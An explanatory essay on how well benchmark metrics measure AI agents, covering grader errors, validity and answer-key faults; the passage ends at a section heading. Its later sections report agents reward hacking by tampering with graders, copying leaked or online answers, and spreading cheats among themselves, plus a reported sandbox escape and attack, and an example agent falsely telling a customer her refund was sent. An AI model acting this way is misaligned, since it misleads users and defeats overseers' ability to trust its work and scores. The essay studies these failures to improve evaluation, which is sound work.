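# How well common performance metrics measure AI agents: task completion, tool-call accuracy, latency, robustness and communication

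## What an agent score measures and what would make it valid

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a database query or a payment function, and reading the results. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and gather information. To choose between two agents, or to decide if one is ready for work, they mostly look at five measures: how often the agent completes its tasks, how accurately it calls tools, how fast it is, how well it performs when conditions change, and how well it communicates. Each measure comes from a test, and the test's design limits what anyone can conclude from the result.

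The word "agent" has no agreed meaning, which makes comparison harder. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI's stresses independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. They warn that researchers can end up testing systems with quite different abilities under the same name.

### From an attempt to a number

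A test starts with a task, which consists of a goal for the agent and criteria for success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets its tasks in a fictional online shop and a fictional airline. Each task contains an instruction for a simulated user (a language model that plays the customer) and a list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. The agent sees neither the instruction nor the list. The database after those changes is the gold state, and Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until only one final database could count as right.

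The agent's environment is everything it can read or change. For the airline, this includes the database, the tools that query and update it, a policy document and the customer. In τ-bench, the database responds to a given call the same way every time, but the customer's wording varies between attempts.

Between the model and the environment sits the scaffold, the code that turns a model into an agent: prompts, the loop that calls the model again after each result, memory, access to tools. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a pair, the model plus this surrounding code, and argue that performance comes from the pairing. A score therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold. (Guo and colleagues call the scaffold an "execution harness". In its other common sense, a harness is the evaluation code, which runs the tasks, grades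 them and logs the results.)

Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. A grader then judges the attempt, and may be a test suite, a comparison with the gold state, a match against a known answer, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads the record. Graders make mistakes, and even a faultless grader can only judge the evidence it is given. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

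τ-bench checks both the database and the conversation. Its reward is a product of two terms, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database equals the gold state, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be necessary for success without being sufficient. An agent that sends back a customer's order without first asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy and can still pass.

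The last step is to average the verdicts. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, the task completion rate is the sum of the verdicts divided by T × K, for T tasks with K attempts each. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this mean does not distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, and that it counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as the same failure. Other summaries of the same verdicts include pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, and pass^k, the chance that all k pass.

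### The five metrics

| Metric | How the number arises | Claim that people usually rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion rate | attempts that the grader passes ÷ all attempts | The agent can do this kind of job |
| Tool-call accuracy | calls with the right tool and the right arguments ÷ all calls | The agent can operate the company's software correctly |
| Latency | seconds from the request to the finished reply, often as a median | The agent is quick enough for a waiting customer, and efficient |
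| Robustness | completion rate under changed conditions ÷ completion rate under the original ones, with a ceiling of 1 | The agent will go on working outside the test |
| Communication | necessary facts that reach the user ÷ all necessary facts, or a judge's rating against a rubric | Customers will come away informed and well treated |

Only the first has something close to a standard form. For latency, Anthropic lists the time to the first token (the first fragment of text the user sees), the time to the last token, and the output speed in between. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. For robustness, the formula is the one Rabanser and colleagues use, which they apply to three kinds of change: faults such as a tool that times out, alterations to the environment such as a new date format, and rewordings of the request. Because the formula is a ratio, it doesn't measure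 how well the agent performs overall. An agent that drops from 90 percent to 81 percent scores 0.9, while one that stays at 40 percent scores 1.

Communication is the most loosely defined of the five metrics. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, treats it as delivery of facts. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) says that an airline or retail attempt passes if the agent has conveyed all the essential information and the database matches the expected state, and that a separate figure records the share of expected actions the agent carried out. Measuring tone, clarity and honesty requires another method, usually an LLM judge with a rubric.

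### An example: the refund on the wrong booking

Suppose a customer has two bookings with an airline. She paid for a trip to Denver herself, and her employer paid for a trip to Boston. She asks the airline's AI agent to move the Denver trip to the following morning, when the flight costs $80 less, and to refund the difference. The airline's policy allows this.

The agent makes five tool calls. It reads her profile, opens the Denver booking, searches the next day's flights, changes the flight and issues a refund of $80. In the last call, it enters the Boston booking number. The refund tool accepts the call because the booking exists and is hers. It pays the money to the card used for that booking, which is her employer's. The agent then thanks her for her patience, gives her the new departure time and tells her that $80 is on its way to her card. The exchange takes 24 seconds.

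The attempt scores 0 on task completion if the grader compares the final database with the gold state, which has a refund on the Denver booking and none on the Boston one. The final database is wrong on both bookings. A judge that reads only the conversation would have no grounds to fail the attempt. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses a deliberately minimal grader that checks only whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred. That grader would pass the attempt because both are true.

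Tool-call accuracy depends heavily on the formula. All five calls are well formed and use the right tool, so checking either gives 100 percent. Four have entirely correct arguments, so counting only those gives 80 percent. If the refund call takes two arguments, a booking number and an amount, one of them is right, and averaging the share of correct arguments over the five calls gives 90 percent. Lassiter and Bent also list a stricter formula, which counts a response as correct only if every tool and parameter matches the reference, so this attempt scores zero.

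The latency of 24 seconds looks good, but an agent that reopened the booking to check the number before paying might have taken 28 seconds and looked worse.

Robustness can't be scored from a single attempt, because it is a ratio of the tasks an agent passes before and after a change, such as rewording the request. If the agent refunds the wrong booking both times, the task adds no passes to either side of the ratio, so the repeated mistake doesn't lower the robustness score.

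The attempt does very well on communication. The reply includes both the departure time and the $80 figure, so a search for the necessary facts finds both. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, a judge checks, among other things, that the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly, and this agent did both. The sentence about her card is false, but a grader could detect this only by comparing the reply with the payment record.

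### Repeatability and validity

The arithmetic behind all these figures is correct, but whether a figure misleads depends on what someone concludes from it. Psychologists came to define the problem with tests the same way. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, holds that validity is a property of a score's meaning and of the actions people base on it, rather than of the test. In the airline attempt, the score of 100 percent shows that all five calls were well formed, but it is not evidence that the agent can handle refunds.

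Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out what such a claim requires. They imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A tester who reports only the correlation doesn't have to interpret the scores. A tester who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence, because it might measure something else, such as academic ambition. Anxiety proneness is a construct, an attribute that the test reflects but does not define. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure tracks the property that people use it to measure. Dependable customer service is also a construct, and a buyer who treats an agent's pass rate on a few dozen airline tasks as grounds for deployment is using that rate to measure it.

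Repeatability is easier to establish than validity and is easily mistaken for it. A grader is repeatable if it returns the same verdict on the same trajectory, and an agent is repeatable, or consistent, if it gets similar results when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The airline agent could send the money to the employer in all of a hundred attempts, and a judge that reads only conversations could pass every one. Both would be perfectly repeatable, but the scores would not be valid, because no customer would have received her refund.

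*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability, or repeatability, is agreement between two measurements made by methods as similar as possible, while validity is agreement between measurements made by methods as different as possible. Running an LLM judge twice tests its reliability. Comparing its verdicts with the database, and then with the customer's card statement, comes closer to testing their validity.

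They also require a measure to diverge from measures of other things. Every test score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it, so two scores can rise together merely because they share a method. If one judge rates both politeness and correctness, a pleasant tone may raise both ratings, and their agreement then reflects how the judge rates. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) adds a version of this problem specific to agent tests. When the simulated user is unrealistic, even graders who agree perfectly are grading distorted conversations.

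### Prediction and coverage

A buyer may not care about constructs and only want to know whether a high score today means fewer problems next month. Cronbach and Meehl call this predictive validity. An evaluator measures it by giving the test, collecting an independent criterion later, and computing the correlation between the two. For the airline, the criterion might be the share of customers who write in again about the same refund. But the criterion may be no better than the test. If a customer never checks her card statement, she won't complain, and the airline will record the attempt as a success. Cronbach and Meehl allow for this, noting that people first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of touch and later trusted it over touch.

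Messick names two general threats to validity. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as a set of airline tasks would if no customer in it had two bookings. Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, for example when a grader requires a date format that the task doesn't specify, and irrelevant easiness raises them, as when the model's training data included the task and its answer.

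Experimenters can test for these faults by changing what the score should track and checking whether the score changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) applies this method to agents that analyze scientific data. The experimenters reverse the evidence so that a different answer becomes correct. If the benchmark keeps its old answer key, an agent that ignores the evidence still gets full credit, and one that follows it gets zero. In the airline case, a check on the form of the refund call gives full marks whether the customer asked about Denver or Boston, so it cannot measure whether she got what she asked for.

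Weaknesses at different stages may also compound. Caban proposes that the validity of a whole evaluation is at most the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulated user and its grader. If these stages lose 30, 20 and 25 percent of the valid signal, 42 percent remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a theorem. It assumes that the stages fail independently, and it is unclear in what unit a set of tasks could be 70 percent valid, so the formula is more useful as a warning that losses can compound than as an estimate of validity.

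### When the measure becomes a target

A benchmark score can be valid at first and lose its validity once developers start working to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents, divides this effect into four mechanisms, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018).

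The mildest form, regressional Goodhart, requires no bad behavior. The score correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the top scorer among many agents probably ranks first partly because of luck or some quirk of the test. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimization pushes the agent into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. For example, cutting the airline agent's response time from a minute to 24 seconds may remove only unnecessary delay, but cutting it to 10 seconds may remove the step in which the agent reads the booking.

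The causal mechanism applies when the score and the goal were correlated but neither caused the other. Customers who were served well may tend to have received polite messages, but making messages more polite doesn't get anyone a refund. In the adversarial mechanism, someone or something exploits the measure. A developer can tune an agent to a known grader, and training can lead an agent to the same result without the developer intending it. The agent's version is usually called reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. If the communication check searches the reply for "$80", training against that check rewards an agent for writing "$80", whether or not it has paid anyone.

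## How task completion is graded, and how often the verdict is wrong

The task completion rate is an average of verdicts, some of which are wrong. A grader can pass an attempt that did not achieve the goal (a false pass) or fail one that did (a false fail). Both errors occur even when nobody is trying to exploit the grader, because the grader's evidence can be misleading and the people who write the tasks and answer keys make mistakes.

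### Four kinds of grader

Programming benchmarks mostly grade agents with test suites. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a bug report from a real open-source project and edits the code. The benchmark then runs unit tests, short programs that each call part of the code and check the result. The verdict covers only the situations the tests reproduce. A patch that fixes the reported bug but crashes on an empty file will pass if no test uses an empty file. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found passes without a correct patch on 5.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The paper also reports that inadequate tests put 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

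*Veritas* (2026) checks test suites by submitting solutions that are almost right. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 such solutions on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and 46 of 146 on tasks from TB-Science. Real agents also make cruder mistakes, which the tests may catch more easily, so these shares are not false-pass rates for real agents.

Final-state checks suit tasks that change records. The harness compares the database after the attempt with the correct final state, so it detects a refund on the wrong booking whatever the agent tells the customer. But it ignores the steps the agent took, and it depends on how completely the benchmark defines success. Zhu and colleagues require that the benchmark accept every end state a successful attempt can reach, check records the agent was supposed to leave alone, and use a target state complex enough that a trivial change can't produce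 it.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows why the second requirement matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to move a review meeting to 11 a.m., and the guests include people from outside the company. The agent moves the meeting but also sends the outside guests new invitations, which the user did not request. The attempt still passes a check on the meeting's start time.

Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, measured how much agents' scores drop when grading also checks whether they broke any constraints. They built a simulated company IT system in which one change automatically triggers others. For example, assigning an employee another device can lower her security clearance, which can then remove equipment she already had. They scored 50 tasks twice, first on whether the agent reached the goal and then on whether it did so without breaking a constraint.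 Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 38 percent to 6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 32 percent to 4 percent. If respecting the constraints is part of the task, most of the passes under goal-only scoring were wrong.

τ-bench fails the third requirement on many tasks. Some of its customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a nonrefundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. The gold state is then the original database, so an agent that returns empty replies passes. Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent scores 38 percent on the airline tasks, above the 35 percent of a real agent built on GPT-4o. On the retail tasks, it can pass only 6 percent this way. In the successor benchmark τ²-bench, *Veritas* counts 24 airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. Doing nothing failed on all 72 Terminal-Bench and TB-Science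 tasks in the same experiments, so the weakness is avoidable. Where it exists, a completion rate needs the do-nothing score beside it.

Answer matching compares the agent's reply with a reference text. WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate websites, includes a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the grader marked the reply wrong because the key required the name alone. Searching the reply for the name would accept this answer, but it would also accept "not Acadia" or a list of every park in the country. Zhu and colleagues note that an agent could pass a few τ-bench tasks by printing the entire database.

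LLM judges can handle varied wording and unexpected routes, so companies use them where no answer key exists. Their weakness is that much of their evidence comes from the agent. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It found the right cereal but stopped without buying it, and the judge wrote that it had made the purchase. In another case, an agent opened the wrong product page and wrote in its reasoning that it was the right one. The judge had no screenshot and accepted this.

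### Estimating the true rate

If an evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra gives an estimate of the true completion rate. Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeeded and q the share that the grader passed. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of true failures that pass, and b the false-fail rate, the share of true successes that fail. The passes consist of the successes that the grader recognized and the failures that it missed:

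q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Collecting the terms in p gives q = a + p(1 − a − b), and therefore

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the grader passes 60 percent of attempts, wrongly passing 5 percent of failures (a = 0.05) and wrongly failing 15 percent of successes (b = 0.15). Then the true success rate is p = 0.55 / 0.80, or about 0.69, so the reported score is about nine points too low. In a run of 1,600 attempts, 1,100 would be true successes, of which 935 pass, and 500 would be failures, of which 25 pass. The total is 960 passes, or 60 percent.

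An audit of verdicts doesn't directly yield a or b, as the same counts show. The grader issued 640 fails, and 165 of them (26 percent) were wrong. But b is only 15 percent, because it is those 165 wrong fails divided by the 1,100 true successes.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurately the error rates are known. If the evaluator knows only that a is between 0.02 and 0.08 and b is between 0.10 and 0.20, the true rate could be anywhere from 63 to 74 percent. As a + b approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the verdicts provide almost no information about success.

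If the error rates are the same for all agents, the better agent still has the higher expected score. But with the rates above, a true gap of ten points shrinks to an observed gap of eight, which chance can hide more easily on a small benchmark. When the error rates differ between agents, the order can reverse. Suppose one agent truly succeeds on 70 percent of attempts and another on 65 percent, and a is 0.05 for both. The first writes its answers in full sentences, which an exact-match grader often rejects, so its b is 0.25 while the other's is 0.10. The first agent then scores 54 percent and the second 60 percent, so the worse agent ranks higher. Applying one average correction to both scores would not fix the order.

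### Comparisons with expert judgment

The data of Lù and colleagues show such a reversal. Six experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories by agents built on four models, on five web benchmarks. On WebArena, the experts judged that the GPT-4o agent completed 42.3 percent of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3 percent, but the benchmark's own rules gave them 25.6 and 29.5 percent. On WorkArena++, a set of office tasks, GPT-4o led by 18.4 percent to 13.8 under the experts' verdicts and trailed by 4.6 to 11.5 under the rules. An LLM judge based on GPT-4o also put Qwen ahead on both benchmarks. The percentages imply about 78 WebArena tasks per agent, so Qwen's lead there under the rules amounts to only three tasks. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in how far the rules' WebArena scores fell below the experts', which was 17 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Qwen.

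Across all five benchmarks, 83.8 percent of the attempts that the official rules passed were true successes, but the rules passed only 55.9 percent of the true successes, a false-fail rate of about 0.44. The 12 LLM judges recognized more of the successes, but no more than 70 percent of any judge's passes were correct. Switching from rules to a judge could have raised an agent's score sharply with no change in the agent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

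In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked only failures, using 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as fails. Two LLM judges labeled all 150, and two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including every case where the judges disagreed. They found that 15.3 percent of the fail verdicts were wrong (95 percent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in another seven the task was broken.

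| Benchmark | Work | Fails audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | desktop software | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | websites, with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | research on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

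The causes varied with the type of grader. WebArena's answer matching rejected acceptable answers. OSWorld's state checks missed valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench uses live websites, and its agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. The samples are small, so WorkArena's zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of around 10 percent.

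The labels are also uncertain. On the 104 attempts that people reviewed, the share of verdicts rated wrong ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 percent, depending on the judge or group. Without screenshots, one LLM judge found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

Because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, their audit contains no evidence about false passes, which could offset or outweigh the false fails. It therefore can't show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall. The 15.3 percent also isn't b in the formula. Leaving aside the broken tasks, 10.7 percent of the fails were false, and the false-fail rate this implies depends on how often agents pass. If every pass is correct, the rate is about 30 percent when agents pass 20 percent of attempts and less than 3 percent when they pass 80 percent.

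### A judge that agrees with itself

Im compared a final-state check with an LLM judge on 2,160 recorded attempts at customer-service tasks in the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench. The judge, based on GPT-4.1 mini, was given each conversation and its tool calls, but not the correct final state. When run twice on the same attempt, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. However, it agreed with the state check on only 56.2 percent of attempts, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 attempts that the state check failed.

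High self-agreement is to be expected from a judge that passes nearly everything, as this one did. Im's counts imply that it passed 2,065 of the 2,160 attempts, or 95.6 percent. Two judges that passed attempts at random at that rate would agree about 92 percent of the time.

To find out which grader was right, two people labeled 120 of the attempts without seeing either grader's verdicts. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels count about 57 percent of attempts as handled correctly. Im reports each grader's errors as shares of all attempts, and dividing these by the shares of true failures and true successes gives the formula's a and b. For the state check, a is about 0.16 and b about 0.20. For the judge, a is about 0.92 and b about 0.03. This makes 1 − a − b only about 0.04 for the judge, so one extra point on its score would correspond to more than 20 points of true performance,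 and no correction could make the score usable. The state check is much more accurate, but it is still wrong too often for its score to be taken as the true success rate.

The labeled attempts include 11 forbidden writes, which are database changes that the agent should not have made. In one, the agent canceled a reservation against policy. The judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11, depending on whether it had the policy document and the full transcript. A larger model, GPT-4.1, passed 9 without the policy and 10 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the experiment, passed 6 without the policy. Adding the policy made it stricter but no better at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones. It passed none of the forbidden writes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 attempts that the annotators considered entirely correct.

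The state check failed all 11, and so did Im's minimal grader, which checks only for unexpected or missing database changes. The minimal grader wrongly failed only 2 of the 55 fully correct attempts, but it can't replace a full state check because it missed 25 attempts in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The sample of 11 is small, and the two annotators, one of whom is Im, work at the same organization. Still, checking the database for changes detected forbidden writes better than reading the conversation did, so a company that relies on a judge would do well to check the record of changes separately.

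### Errors in tasks and answer keys

If the gold state is wrong, a state check fails correct work every time, so repeating the task doesn't average the error away. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated that faults in τ-bench's data limited scores to about 70 percent on the airline tasks and 92 percent on the retail tasks. For an agent that makes no mistakes, the airline limit means a false-fail rate of about 0.30. They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones too vague. For example, a customer asks to pay "with the credit card" when she has several on file.

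Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set, which cites SABER, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. That count is compatible with a 70 percent ceiling, because an agent can still pass some flawed tasks. Princeton HAL now bases its main results on the other 26 tasks. This makes the score more reliable, but with so few tasks, each one is worth almost four percentage points.

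Revising a task can leave the cause of a wrong verdict in place. τ³-bench, a later version, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven tasks, all among the 29, for which the airline's policy supports more than one answer. The revision changed the customers' instructions or the expected actions, but not the policy. Two of the tasks depend on the same clause, yet the agent is now expected to allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other.

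The communication part of an answer key can also be wrong. In a τ²-bench case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of her other upcoming flights. They cost $402 and $306, and the agent tells her $708. The final database and all five expected tool calls are correct, but the attempt fails because the grader searches the reply for "1628," which does not answer her question.

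Jin, Choi and colleagues, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, find the same problem in benchmarks for systems that turn questions into database queries. Benchmark builders can catch many such errors with little effort by running the reference solution through the grader and by reading the trajectories of strong agents that fail an easy task.

### Right outcome, skipped check

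An agent can pass a task by reaching the correct outcome through unreliable behavior. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says she made it this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent cancels it without looking up the booking date. She was telling the truth, so the final database matches the gold state and the agent passes. If she had lied, the same behavior would have broken the policy.

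Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, measured how often agents reach the correct final state without making a check that the policy requires. They ran agents based on six models four times on each of the 50 tasks in a corrected τ²-bench airline set. For every call that changed the database, a program identified the information the policy required and searched the earlier tool results for it. Among trajectories with such calls, between 8 and 17 percent reached the correct final state without a required check. These percentages count trajectories that failed for other reasons in the total, so the share among passing trajectories would be higher. The check agents most often skipped was confirming that a new flight was available before moving a customer to it.

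Rabinovich and colleagues added the flight-status lookup tool themselves because the benchmark lacked one. This might have inflated the count, although their program also accepted the same information from other tools, such as a flight search. The version of the method they adopted made no errors on about 400 hand-labeled trajectories, but one of the researchers did all the labeling. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports much higher figures with a different denominator. In passing runs by a standard agent, 25.4 percent of the calls that changed the airline database and 47.6 percent of those that changed the retail database lacked a required earlier lookup.

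Whether these attempts count as false passes depends on how the score is used. If it is used to count how many of these customers got the right result, the passes are correct. If a company uses it to predict how the agent will treat mistaken or dishonest customers, the passes overstate the agent's reliability, because the test customers happened to be truthful. A final-state check can't distinguish an agent that verifies customers' claims from one that doesn't unless some tasks include a false claim.

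### All or nothing, or partial credit

The scores described so far count each attempt as a pass or a fail. Partial credit instead gives an attempt a share of the points for the steps or requirements it satisfies. Newer benchmarks for long tasks have begun to use it, such as Odysseys, which grades web tasks step by step against a rubric, according to Dong and colleagues.

Partial credit is most useful on tasks so long that few agents finish them. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a person about 1.6 hours. Suppose a task has 30 steps, all of them necessary, and one agent gets each step right 80 percent of the time and another 90 percent. If the steps are independent, the first agent completes 0.1 percent of such tasks and the second about 4 percent. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, the first would most likely pass none and the second two, a difference that could easily be luck. With partial credit,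 they would score about 80 and 90 percent, and a developer could tell much sooner whether a change had helped.

Partial credit also reduces the effect of some grading errors. Suppose a judge checks ten requirements and wrongly rejects each satisfied one 5 percent of the time, independently. If a single rejection fails the whole attempt, the judge will fail about 40 percent of perfect attempts. With partial credit, a perfect attempt loses only 5 percent of its points on average.

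The main argument for binary scoring is that it reflects what the user receives. The airline agent that refunded the wrong booking made four of its five calls correctly, so a step-by-step rubric might give it 80 percent. But the customer got no refund, the airline paid money to the wrong card, and an agent that did nothing would have left less to repair. Partial credit rewards each correct step, though in many tasks the steps have value only if the last one is right. Someone also has to choose the weights. If reading the customer's profile earns as much as issuing the refund, an agent can gain points on easy steps without finishing more tasks. Binary scoring needs no weights, and its result is easier to interpret, provided that the pass condition is right.

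Developers who want partial credit mainly to learn why an agent fails can instead do what Dong and colleagues do, which is to keep the success rate as the headline figure and attach a diagnosis to each failure. The diagnosis gives developers details they couldn't get from a score of zero or 40 percent. Of the 122 genuine failures in the audit, 36 came from agents that repeated an action with no effect, including one that clicked the same button 27 times.

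A benchmark can report both scores. Full completion is better for deciding whether to give an agent the work, while partial credit is better for tracking progress on tasks that agents rarely finish. Partial credit still needs a safeguard against rewarding harmful actions. Gupta and colleagues set a task's success score to zero if the agent broke any constraint, and the same rule would work for a partial score. The task with the misdirected refund would then score zero, however many earlier steps were correct.

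## How agents and developers can raise a completion rate without doing the work

Besides the accidental grading errors described so far, a completion rate can rise because an agent or its developer has found an easier way to pass the tasks than doing them. The agent may exploit the checks, already know the answers or find them online. The developer may pick the settings, retries or tasks that give the highest rate.

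### Exploiting the checks

Coding agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated computer on which they can read files, write code and run programs. They often also have access to the files that determine their score. An agent may alter a test, write code that returns the expected outputs without computing them, invent a log or copy a reference solution left on the disk. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with graders. R&D World reports that every run contained reward hacking on some tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

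Agents can pass many benchmark tasks without doing the work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit that had three frontier models look for exploits in 1,860 command-line tasks, without access to the graders' code. They found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22 percent. On the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, 47 of the 89 tasks were exploitable. These figures count tasks that an agent can cheat on if it tries, and don't measure how often agents cheat unprompted. Exploitable tasks are also hard to fix, because they often have several weaknesses and closing one leaves the others open.

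A model can learn exploits during training that nobody was looking for. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which the model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20 percent over a weekend. At about 64 percent, the model would have been first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones. No other benchmark showed the jump, so the team became suspicious and found that the task files still included the project's version history, which gave away the answers.

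Agents that see each other's work can also learn to cheat from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated if it had been accepted, and 34 percent cheated if an AI reviewer had rejected it. If agents share a record during a benchmark, their attempts are not independent, and removing one cheated pass from the results doesn't undo its effect on later attempts.

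The most extreme known case combined both problems. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

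### Leaked answers

Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's tasks or solutions. It is hard to detect in a single run, because a remembered solution passes the tests like any other and the trajectory may look normal. Evaluators instead compare groups of tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found that performance on the problems most similar to the training data differed by 32 to 62.5 percent from performance on the least similar ones. Evaluators can also compare problems published before and after a model's training data ends. Neither comparison is conclusive, because familiar or older problems may be easier.

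Looking up answers online during a test is easier to catch because the agent's search queries appear in the transcript. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string. It found that GPT-5 had used an answer from the internet to solve a puzzle in three cases and o3 in one, and it found no cases for the other models. SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software projects, has a similar weakness because the maintainers have since fixed those bugs, and an agent with internet access can look up the newer code.

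Later measurements of cheating on Cybench are far higher. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web search tools and 23 of the puzzles. In 78 of the 210 passes (37 percent), the model cheated by looking up solutions or by reading flags and grading files in the sandbox. Part of the difference arises because the researchers looked for more kinds of cheating and gave the agents no warning that might have discouraged it.

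### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the SWE-bench coding tasks from which human reviewers had removed broken and unclear ones. It soon became the standard measure of progress in AI coding. Developers included their scores in launch announcements, and companies used the scores to choose products. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured the abilities of the strongest coding models.

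Ganhotra summarizes the three reasons OpenAI gave. Some tests were too narrow and rejected correct patches over an unstated detail, such as the name of a helper function in the reference solution. Others were too broad and checked for behavior the task description didn't mention. Because the tasks and solutions were public, a high score might also reflect what a model had seen in training.

The first two faults lower scores and the third raises them, but together they make high scores suspicious. If a test requires a function name that appears only in the reference solution, an agent that has never seen the solution can pass only by luck. The more such tasks a model passes, the stronger the evidence that it has memorized the solutions. A gap of a few points between two leading models had therefore stopped being good evidence about which was better, though this does not mean that all progress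 on the benchmark since 2024 was memorization.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later. Scores on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited those tasks and had five software engineers review each one it had flagged. It concluded that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. It didn't publish the verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot recompute earlier scores without the broken ones.

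Developers knew about the leakage and still published the scores. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it wrote in a footnote to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic included a similar footnote about several versions of SWE-bench when it announced Claude Opus 4.7.

### Favorable settings, retries and subsets

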